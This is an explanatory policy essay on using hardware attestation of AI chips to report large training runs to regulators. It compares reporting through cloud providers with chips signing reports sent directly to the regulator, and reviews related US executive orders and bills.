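# Cloud Providers as Trusted Intermediaries in Hardware-Attested Compute Reporting

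## How a chip's signed report travels from a data centre to a regulator

Hardware-attested compute reporting is a proposed way for governments to track who uses large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence. It relies on attestation, a feature of recent server chips that lets a chip sign a statement about its identity and software with a key held in the hardware. Anyone with the right certificates can check the signature remotely. Chip makers and cloud companies developed attestation so that customers could put secret data on rented machines. Some AI governance researchers would like regulators to use it too, as evidence of who is running which chips. No government appears to operate such a scheme in full.

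Suppose the law requires a company to report any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of that size would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The regulator needs to know whether a particular customer had that many chips working on one job for that long.

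The chips are usually in data centres run by a compute provider, a company that rents out or operates large-scale computing hardware. The largest providers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. The provider knows who rented what. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers hold at least billing information and basic technical data on hardware use, but cannot check finer details, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The customer knows what the job was, and the chip's manufacturer can tell a genuine chip from a fake. The regulator starts with none of this information and has to decide whose signature to accept.

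### From a fused key to a checked report

An H100's attestation signature depends on a secret number, the device identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the graphics processing unit (GPU) during manufacture. Each chip has a different key, which nobody can alter afterwards and only a small security processor inside the GPU can read. The key has a public counterpart, which lets other people check signatures but not make them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the H100 signs its reports, partly from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, because NVIDIA publishes few of the details.

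A certificate is a signed statement that a public key is genuine. The H100 has a chain of five, from top to bottom: NVIDIA's root certificate, a model certificate, a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the device's identity, and a certificate for the key that signs reports. The key behind each certificate signs the one below it, and the root signs itself. The verifier, meaning the party or service that checks the evidence, keeps its own copy of the root and ignores any copy sent with the other certificates. Otherwise a tampered driver could supply a false root, and false certificates under it would pass. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. The root of trust is the key or component that everything else assumes is trustworthy, together with the organisation behind it, which here are the fused key and NVIDIA.

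So far the chain only establishes that the chip is real. To describe what the machine is running, the hardware takes measurements. A measurement in this field is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software that comes out completely different if anyone changes a single bit. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out the usual order in which a server starts: read-only memory, firmware, bootloader, operating system kernel, hypervisor if there is one, and finally the application. In a measured boot each stage takes the fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the results go into a protected register. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule for adding an entry:

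MR_new = hash(MR_old ∥ hash(measured data))

MR is the register's value and ∥ means joining two strings end to end. Because each new value is computed from the old one, the final value depends on every item and on their order, so nobody can later remove an entry undetected. A routine firmware update also changes the final value, so the verifier needs a current list of acceptable values. The H100 derives its report-signing key from both its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, which ties the signature to the firmware as well as to the chip.

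A dishonest party could record a good signed report and replay it for months. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip includes in what it signs. A matching nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but the chip may have taken the measurements in the report when it booted, weeks earlier. Each exchange also covers only one moment, so a regulator interested in 100 days of use would need many exchanges and some way to account for the gaps between them.

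The chip returns evidence, which is signed data that has not yet been verified. An H100 report holds 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, fetches NVIDIA's signed files of known-good values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the records. If even one record doesn't match, the GPU fails verification.

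NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a finished check reports. The current version has 31 fields per GPU. Most of them describe the check itself, such as whether a certificate had expired or a reference file arrived. The fields about the chip give its model, unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. An optional field lists the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the components that link GPUs to one another, and this is the closest the list comes to describing a cluster. No field gives the customer, the number of operations performed or the chip's location. A regulator with 29,000 of these results would know that 29,000 genuine chips were running approved firmware when the verifier requested their reports. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether one customer used them all for one training run.

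### Attester, verifier, relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for these arrangements. The Internet Engineering Task Force issued it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that does not set a standard. The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a signed result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release a password or admit a laptop to a network. The verifier relies on an endorser, normally the manufacturer, who vouches for the device's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. It also relies on whoever supplies the known-good values and whoever writes its policy, the rules for what passes.

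In a reporting scheme, the chips are attesters, the regulator is the relying party, and the manufacturer (NVIDIA, AMD or Intel) is the endorser. The cloud provider, the manufacturer or the regulator could run the verifier, since one organisation may hold several roles.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns for moving the data. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to the relying party, as a traveller presents a passport at a border. The relying party never sees the evidence itself. In the background-check model, the attester gives the raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without examining it and receives the result, as an employer might ask the police about an applicant. According to Google Cloud, the attester and relying party must agree on a verifier in the passport model,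 while in the background-check model the relying party decides what evidence it wants and picks the verifier.

How much a regulator must trust the provider depends more on who owns the verifier and writes its policy than on the route the evidence takes. The regulator does not rely on the provider's judgment when it accepts a passport from a verifier it runs itself. It gains very little from a background check if it collects the raw evidence and then forwards it to the provider's own checking service.

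Birkholz and colleagues caution that a manufacturer's endorsement shows that a device is genuine, but not that it is the right device. In their example, the owner of an office network wants to admit only the company's laptops, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A regulator has the same problem with chips, and would need something like a chip registry, an official list of chips and their owners, to check the reports against.

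### Who controls each layer

A chip's signed report passes through a stack of equipment and software on its way to the regulator, and the provider controls most of that stack. How much it controls depends on what the customer rents. A managed virtual machine is a simulated computer. The hypervisor, software that the provider normally runs, creates it and assigns chips to it. With bare metal, the customer gets a whole physical server and installs everything from the operating system up.

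| Layer | Managed virtual machine | Bare metal | What a regulator might learn there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Where the chips are, how much electricity they draw |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Which servers exchange data |
| Host firmware and management controller | Provider | Usually provider | Which chips are present, what firmware they have |
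| Hypervisor | Provider | Customer, if there is one | Which virtual machine has which chips |
| Virtual TPM | Provider | Customer, if there is one | What the virtual machine booted |
| Chip allocation | Provider, chip by chip | Provider, server by server | Who has how many chips |
| Billing and usage logs | Provider | Provider, with less detail | Who paid, for how long |
| Operating system and training code | Customer | Customer | What the job was |
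| Fused key in the chip | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Whether the chip is genuine |

The "provider" can be more than one company. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an article from a firm that builds blockchain infrastructure, distinguishes the operator of the workload, the manager of the host software and the owner of the physical server. In a managed cloud, the provider manages the host software and often owns the server too. On bare metal, control of the host software passes to the tenant, along with the ability to tamper with it. A regulator therefore needs to consider more than whether it trusts the cloud provider, because a false record of what booted would most likely come from the provider on a managed machine and from the tenant on a bare-metal one.

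A cloud provider has wide control over the machines it manages. Gu and colleagues list what the designers of confidential computing assume a hostile operator can do: control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, rewrite a GPU's firmware, reassign GPUs between virtual machines, detach them, or remove them from the server. The defence is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose code the chip can attest and whose data the operator is not supposed to be able to read. It aims to keep data secret and intact against all of those powers, but it does not guarantee that anything keeps running. This gap matters for a reporting scheme, because an operator who controls the host can always shut it down and so stop the chip from sending reports.

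### What Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA have deployed

Attestation in commercial clouds already combines signatures from chip makers and cloud providers, often in one bundle of evidence. Much of this happens in the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what a machine booted and signs the record. A rented virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, which is software.

On Azure, Microsoft places the virtual TPM in a "paravisor", a layer of Microsoft code beneath the customer's operating system. The AMD or Intel processor signs a hardware report that covers the paravisor, the virtual machine's firmware and the public half of the virtual TPM's key. The virtual TPM in turn signs the record of the customer's operating system. Microsoft's certificate authority also issues a certificate for the virtual TPM's key. A sceptical regulator could instead start from AMD's or Intel's signature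 and work upwards, but would next have to rely on a fingerprint of software that Microsoft wrote.

A customer can leave all this to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a service that checks the bundle and returns a token signed by Microsoft. To let others check the service itself, Microsoft runs its critical steps inside an Intel SGX enclave, an early kind of trusted execution environment, and includes the enclave's own attestation in the certificate behind each token. A relying party can use this attestation to confirm that the token came from an enclave. To confirm that the enclave holds Microsoft's genuine attestation code, it needs an expected value from Microsoft.

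*TEE engineering Part 1*, a forum post written when Azure machines with Intel's newer TDX technology were still in preview, objects that the user is checking a cloud company's signature on a statement about the machine, and that the code behind the statement is closed. The post also says the provider's signature adds information the chip cannot provide. A token from Microsoft indicates that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud, while a processor's report is equally valid whether the machine is in a hyperscaler's data centre or a basement.

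Google Cloud sorts its virtual machines by root of trust, and how much a verifier must rely on Google varies among them. On machines with AMD's older SEV technology, virtual firmware takes the measurements and the virtual TPM stores and signs them. Google controls both, and its certificate authority certifies the signing key. Google calls this software attestation. With the newer SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor signs the measurements taken at launch, while the virtual TPM still covers the bootloader and everything after it. With Intel TDX, Intel's module holds all the measurements, and someone who took over Google's hypervisor could not forge the report. Even on the Intel machines, though, the hardware can prove only which virtual firmware started, and the verifier relies on a file signed by Google for the known-good value to compare it with.

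Google Cloud also runs a verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, which it describes in the terms of RFC 9334, with Google setting the policy and AMD, Intel and NVIDIA as endorsers. Customers do not have to use it. Google's tutorial *vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine* includes the commands for fetching raw evidence with one's own nonce, so an outsider could build a rival service. Intel's service already does the verifying in one version of Google's Confidential Space product. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed that version, found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation, and concluded that it removes the need for implicit trust in Google. This is the closest deployed arrangement to a regulator running its own verifier, although it is meant to protect customers' secrets, not to count chips.

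NVIDIA's GPUs have their own chain, which leads to NVIDIA in every cloud. The customer can check a GPU locally, inside the virtual machine, or send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a token signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA labels the remote option "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A local check can reassure a customer about a rented GPU, but it would not suit a regulator, because the customer is one of the parties under scrutiny and controls the machine that runs the check.

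Other companies' attestation services depend on NVIDIA's. When a customer asks Intel to attest a processor and a GPU together, Intel's verifier checks the processor, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's token in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a working draft published in May 2026 by staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for these joint results on Azure. The draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. Large training runs need GPUs to exchange data constantly, so the format describes a single virtual machine, not a training cluster. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to its network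 adapters and NVLink switches, which might one day help to show which chips work together.

The draft also distinguishes evidence that a GPU produces "in band", as part of the customer's protected machine, from evidence it produces "out of band", for checks on infrastructure. Out-of-band requests typically go through the server's management controller, which the provider runs. A regulator therefore needs the customer's or the provider's cooperation even to send a chip a request.

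NVIDIA's separate chain depends on the chip maker and the cloud operator being different companies. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, describes that separation as a protection because an attack would require the two companies to collude. It also notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. When they do, the manufacturer's signature and the provider's signature come from the same company, so checking the manufacturer's signature as well adds much less assurance.

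### Carrying a report and being believed

The data crosses the provider's network in every design, so the provider is always an intermediary. It may pass on certificates from the chip maker or issue its own, and Google Cloud does both. For its Intel and AMD machines, Google caches the chip makers' certificates and gives them to customers on request. Google can't alter these certificates undetected, because any change would invalidate the chip maker's signature. For the virtual TPM, Google issues the certificate itself, so a customer who accepts it is trusting Google.

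A cloud provider that only relays signed reports can still delay or withhold them. It cannot alter a report without detection, and the nonce stops it from passing off an old report as new. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* mentions a small example of this power, in which the host can throttle a virtual machine's access to the AMD processor that signs its reports. A regulator may find it hard to tell whether a missing report was withheld or held up by a technical fault, such as a broken cable.

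Three routes to the regulator follow from the choice of whom to believe.

- On the *provider route*, the regulator relies on the provider's own account of its chips, their use and its customers. The provider may attach chip evidence, but the account remains the provider's.
- On the *direct route*, the regulator's verifier checks the chip's evidence itself, against the manufacturer's certificates and known-good values. The provider only carries the data.
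- On the *combined route*, the regulator accepts a report only if the chip evidence and a signed statement from the provider agree. Flashbots has prototyped a binding of this general kind on Google's cloud, to prove that a protected machine sits in a real data centre.

Each route also has to cope with three ways in which a provider might deceive.

- *Misreporting* means that the provider states something false about chips, usage or customers. It might record one customer's 29,000 chips as belonging to four unrelated customers, each below the threshold.
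- *Collusion* means that the provider and a customer agree to give the regulator a false picture. The customer might split its run among shell companies, with the provider knowingly billing each one separately.
- *Selective disclosure* means that the provider passes on only true evidence and withholds the parts that would reveal a breach. If it forwards reports from 20,000 of the 29,000 chips, every signature the regulator receives will be valid.

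## The case for reporting through the cloud provider

A regulator with 29,000 valid chip signatures still doesn't know who the customer was, what the job was or how many operations it took. The cloud provider has records relevant to all three questions, and it already keeps most of them to bill customers and repair machines. Heim and colleagues based their 2024 case for reporting through the provider on this fact.

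They propose four roles for providers. As a *securer*, a provider protects a customer's model from theft with locks, guards, firewalls, and firmware updates. As a *record keeper*, it records who used which hardware and for how long. As a *verifier*, it checks whether a customer's account of its work matches what the machines did. As an *enforcer*, it closes an account, slows a job down, or refuses to start one until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Only record keeping and verification produce information for a regulator, but enforcement also supports the case for reporting through the provider, because a regulator that received its evidence directly from the chips would still have to ask the provider to stop a run.

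Governments already use private companies to screen customers and report on them. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some people away, banks report suspicious transactions, and cloud companies must detect and report child sexual abuse material. Few companies own enough chips to train the most capable models, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator would deal with far fewer intermediaries than a banking regulator does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024).

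Heim and colleagues would limit the scheme to customers with enough computing power to build or run "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. They would also count a company that runs its own data centres as a provider, so that a developer could not avoid the scheme by labelling its use of the chips internal.

### What the provider's records contain

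Heim and colleagues sorted the available data into five kinds, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. A node here is a single server, and telemetry is the stream of measurements that machines send to whoever maintains them.

| Data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
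| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node telemetry | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable, as the provider can't normally look |

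The row that names the customer is the least reliable. A customer can't easily hide the rental of 29,000 chips from the cloud provider that supplies and bills for them, but that customer may be a shell company with plausible papers. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client and its beneficial owners, the people or firms that ultimately control it. Doing this for every cloud customer would be too expensive, but it looks affordable for the handful that rent at frontier scale.

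The records are more useful together. Suppose a customer splits one training run on 29,000 chips among four shell companies. The chips' signed reports look the same whether there is one customer or four, and the billing system shows four accounts with about 7,250 chips each. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so the provider's network equipment would register heavy traffic between the four accounts. Heim and colleagues treat such traffic as a sign that machines share a job, even when nobody can tell what the job is. The provider also knows the layout of its network, so it can tell which servers could have worked together.

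On a bare-metal rental the provider may lose the measurements from inside each server, but it keeps the cluster telemetry.

Providers' terms generally bar them from looking at customers' code and data without permission, unless the cluster's health or a legal order requires it, and Heim and colleagues oppose changing this for regulatory purposes. US rules in force when they wrote had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under this restriction, a provider has no way to tell such a model from any other. Heim and colleagues hope that trusted execution environments will eventually let a customer prove to the provider, or directly to the regulator, a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

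### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code. The crudest method uses only the terms of the rental. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network for three months is probably training a large model.

Finer methods use telemetry. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, to move data between servers in patterns that depend on how the developer divided the work, and to exchange little data with the internet. A model that answers the public's questions, by contrast, has to receive them and send back answers. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, providers indicated that they often already collect such measurements to understand customers' jobs and improve their services.

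Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware setups it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few. It runs or simulates known jobs on each setup and uses the results to set thresholds or train a machine-learning classifier. Any customer who wants one of those setups must pass an identity check and declare what the hardware is for. The provider then compares the declaration with the classifier's output, and its staff investigate doubtful cases.

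The most encouraging evidence that classifiers can do this comes from an academic dataset. In 2022 Tang and colleagues introduced the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has node telemetry from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers that Weiss and colleagues trained on it that year reached 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers had similar results on scientific computing jobs between 2017 and 2021, in some cases from power readings alone.

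Heim and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not carry over to a commercial cluster. The researchers generated most of the labelled examples by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers use. They covered only a few hardware setups and sizes. And a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A further difficulty is that the classifiers had to tell apart jobs that used ten different model architectures, or neural network designs, whereas a regulator wants to know whether a job is a very large training run. Good performance on the first task is only indirect evidence of good performance on the second.

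The third reason is more serious than it may look. Suppose a provider classifies 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are reportable training runs, and its classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction. It catches 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980, so only about one flag in six is correct. If the provider first discards every job too small to reach the legal threshold and 100 remain, the same classifier produces only four false alarms. A usable scheme would therefore rely mainly on billing records to narrow the list, with the classifier as a second check on the jobs that remain.

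All of these results date from 2022 or earlier, and the signature of a frontier run changes as developers change their methods. Heim and colleagues expected this and wanted providers to keep updating their classifiers. Reinforcement learning is likely to make training harder to identify, because the model generates large amounts of output while it learns, and that part of the training would look like ordinary use.

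Some customers will also try to fool the classifier, perhaps by using unusual number formats, sending decoy traffic to outside networks or deliberately leaving chips underused. These tricks all waste computing power, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste could deter customers when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. This seems right for a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, but a state-backed developer with a military reason for secrecy might well pay the extra.

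### Counting the operations

Compute accounting is the simpler task of estimating how many operations a customer has used. When the provider knows only what it rented out, the estimate is:

C = N × P × u × t

C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, P each chip's peak speed in operations per second, u the fraction of that peak the job achieves, and t the rental time in seconds. The billing system supplies N and t, and the manufacturer publishes P, but u has to be assumed.

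The value assumed for u matters near a legal threshold. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example reach 10^26 operations in 100 days when u is 40 per cent, but only 8.5 × 10^25 when u is 34 per cent. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent, and estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26. Their figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, well below the 10^15 in the earlier example. Two people calculating in good faith could therefore disagree by nearly a factor of two about how many chip-days trigger a report. A reporting rule would have to fix the assumptions in advance, or set u at 100 per cent and treat the result as a ceiling.

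Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. AI chips have performance counters that count the instructions they execute, though a provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The flow of data in and out of a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power draw gives a rougher one, since it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Even a perfect count is only an upper bound on any one training run, because the customer may have used some of the operations for other jobs. A total below the threshold therefore rules out a training run above it, but a higher total is only a reason to look more closely.

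Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose a developer trains a model at four providers in turn, using 29,000 chips for 25 days at each. Each provider counts 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. But each also sees a customer computing at about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, fast enough to reach the threshold in 100 days, and can ask what the customer is doing.

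They also argue that splitting a run among providers is hard. If the threshold sits slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing power, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. Finding that many with enough chips would be difficult, and doing so unnoticed would be harder still. This argument works for a run at ten times the threshold, but a run at one and a half times the threshold needs only two providers, and neither would see a total that required a report.

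Providers would have to share information about their customers to catch that case. Heim and colleagues recommend a technical system for doing so without exposing confidential details, but acknowledge that competition law may prevent this. Chips that reported directly to a government would avoid this problem, because one office would receive reports from every provider's machines.

### Reporting only on suspicion

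Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than send every measurement to the government. Providers would keep the underlying records and release them under a warrant or another existing legal power. For planning, the government could receive anonymous totals showing how the country uses its computing power. Providers might still have to report every very large training run, whether or not it looked suspicious.

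Under this arrangement, the state would see less than it would through a continuous feed of chip reports. Most customers would never appear in a government file. The government would have no standing collection of telemetry that it could later use for other purposes, or that a developer's competitors could steal from or lobby to access. Heim and colleagues compare the system to selective tax audits, where the authority examines a minority of returns but everyone has to keep receipts.

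Allison and Triolo propose a version in which the provider tells the government even less. Developers would report their training runs to their own national governments, which could share selected details with one another. US cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported, and would not routinely pass information about foreign companies' training runs to the US government.

If providers report only on suspicion, a regulator that receives no reports from a provider for a year can't tell whether the customers obeyed the law, the classifier missed something, or the staff never looked. Banks face penalties for failing to report, and their supervisors can examine the files on transactions that a bank decided not to report. A cloud scheme would need the same right to inspect unreported cases, so the state would see somewhat more than it would under the simplest version of the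 proposal.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the Cloud Security Act

The United States came close to legally requiring cloud providers to report. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, it called for companies to declare any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with internal networking above 100 gigabits a second. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, it called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

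A cluster would need more than 100,000 H100s to cross the cluster threshold, so a company could complete the 29,000-chip run without having to declare the cluster. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, and that the order relied on American developers to report their own training runs without specifying how to check those reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check them, and to identify large domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

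The Commerce Department published a proposed rule on cloud providers' foreign customers in January 2024. Under the rule, as Allison and Triolo describe it, providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and identify beneficial owners. If a provider or a reseller of its services learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model, the provider would have to report the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. The government could order a provider to close or refuse an account if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a record of sponsoring hacking.

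Much of that report would have been second-hand. As Allison and Triolo observe, a provider can see heavy use of computing power but would probably have to ask the customer about safety testing or past breaches. So the regulator would have received the provider's own measurements along with answers copied from the customer's form, all under the provider's name.

Industry's reaction to such rules has been mixed. In 2023, Microsoft discussed identity checks for customers who rent frontier-scale hardware. The idea of checking cloud customers goes back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack. Allison and Triolo report that work on it stalled early in the Biden administration amid pushback from industry. A 2023 report from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president, criticised identity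 checks on all foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, harmful to privacy and bad for American providers' competitiveness, as Heim and colleagues note. Most of this criticism is weaker against a scheme that covers only the few customers who rent at frontier scale.

Commerce had hoped to issue a final rule by the end of 2024. Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and the proposed rule appears never to have taken effect. In 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for requiring providers to verify their customers and report to federal authorities, and noted that both the Trump and Biden administrations had already proposed such a requirement.

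Congress has since approached the subject through export controls. These restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which may still be able to rent the same chips in the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that providers would have to verify customers and document transactions to comply (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). This would create better records, though a licensing rule of this kind would not itself require providers to report large training runs.

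The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version of the bill defines a provider too narrowly, because it covers companies that rent out raw computing infrastructure but not managed platforms on which the same customer could train the same model. Any reporting duty built on that definition would also miss those platforms.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has drafted two approaches to reporting. His January draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require providers to check the identities of foreign customers. They would have to send the results to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency whenever a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", a category taken from tax law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the regulations.

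His second bill, announced with John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, is much milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546, would amend the federal law on when communications and cloud companies may disclose customers' data. That law generally prohibits them from giving customer content or records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. The bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). In the same announcement, Moolenaar said the bill would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the sponsors' summary mentions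 only voluntary reports.

The Cloud Security Act would remove an obstacle to the kind of reporting on suspicion that Heim and colleagues recommend, but it would not require providers to report. It also concerns foreign adversaries, so it would not help a regulator check an American developer's training run.

The frontier AI bills of 2026 focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by the size of the AI developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act would use computing power as one measure of which companies it covers, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise that threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Two later proposals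 also focus on developers, judging by a December 2026 summary in the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law. If one passes, the government will have developers' figures to check, and cloud providers' records would be an obvious source to check them against.

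### Who checks the provider

The main objection to reporting through the cloud provider is the provider's conflict of interest. It earns money from the customers it would report on, and may have invested in them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that when a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress in AI.

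Heim and colleagues respond by proposing to regulate the providers as well. Inspectors would make unannounced checks and investigate suspicious cases. A chip registry would let a regulator compare the number of chips a provider had bought with the number it had declared. Providers might need a licence, as the operators of water and power systems do in some countries, and those that broke the rules could lose their licence or their access to new chips. A whistleblower scheme would let employees report false records. In the longer term, Heim and colleagues would add rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly use competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

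Other writers want to regulate cloud companies for broader reasons, which could make these controls easier to introduce. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) calls cloud computing a $600 billion market that is "unregulated and underanalyzed". Its proposals include identity checks on customers, designation as critical infrastructure, and limits on foreign ownership. An appendix covers cloud companies' conflicts of interest across the AI industry. A regulator with this authority over providers would already have inspectors and penalties in place when it began asking about training runs.

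These safeguards would catch different kinds of lies. The chip registry could expose a hidden cluster, but it would do little to catch a provider that declared all its chips and attributed them to the wrong customers. To detect that, the regulator would need to inspect the billing and network records or hear from a whistleblower. A large false report would be hard to hide, since the people who allocate the chips, maintain the network and send the bills would each have seen part of the truth. But inspections only deter false reporting if they happen often enough, and the government would need skilled staff to carry them out.

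The reply is weakest for companies that train models on their own chips, as several of the largest developers do. They have no rental contract, no bill and no outside customer whose declaration they could compare with the telemetry. Heim and colleagues suggest closer supervision and whistleblower schemes here too, and accept that the regulator may have to inspect these data centres itself.

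## The case for sending evidence directly from chip to regulator

Inspections, licences and whistleblower schemes all aim to make a cloud provider's reports believable. Supporters of the direct route want a regulator that doesn't have to rely on them. If a chip signs its own report with a key that the provider can't read, the regulator can check the signature itself, whether or not the provider is honest.

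Confidential computing already works on this principle because its designers assumed that the hypervisor might be hostile. A regulator that distrusts a provider is in much the same position as a customer who does, and could use the same signatures.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, makes the policy argument. It warns that competition may lead companies to release AI models without adequate safety checks, and argues that government bodies are better placed to require them. To do so, a government needs claims about computing use that outsiders can verify. Such claims could also reassure developers who might otherwise break the rules because they suspect their rivals of doing so.

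*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) applies the argument to rival states. A neutral inspector could visit each side's data centres and report only whether it had complied, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would trust anyone to do this. They propose building the compliance check into the hardware instead. Reporting through cloud providers would help little here, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust reports from the other country's companies.

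The comparison with confidential computing is limited because a customer who puts secret data on a rented machine wants accurate evidence about that machine, while a customer who is hiding a training run does not. Either the provider or the customer may therefore want to deceive the regulator, so the direct route must prevent both from changing what the chip reports.

### One report, from enrolment to the next challenge

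Nobody appears to have built a complete system for direct reporting, but the existing attestation features and the hardware proposals together imply that it would work in five steps.

1. *Enrolment.* The manufacturer sends the regulator each new chip's identifier and certificate. The regulator's verifier checks the certificate chain, then enters the chip in a registry with its owner and site. The chip receives the regulator's public key, so that it can recognise the regulator's requests and encrypt its replies.
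2. *Challenge.* The verifier sends the chip a signed request that contains a nonce and a deadline. The request crosses the provider's network.
3. *Reply.* The chip combines the nonce with its firmware measurements and a running count of the operations it has performed. It signs the result and encrypts it so that only the regulator can read it.
4. *Check.* The verifier decrypts the reply, checks the signature, certificates and nonce, and compares the measurements with known-good values. It then subtracts the previous count from the new one.
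5. *Next challenge.* The verifier records the result and schedules the next request.

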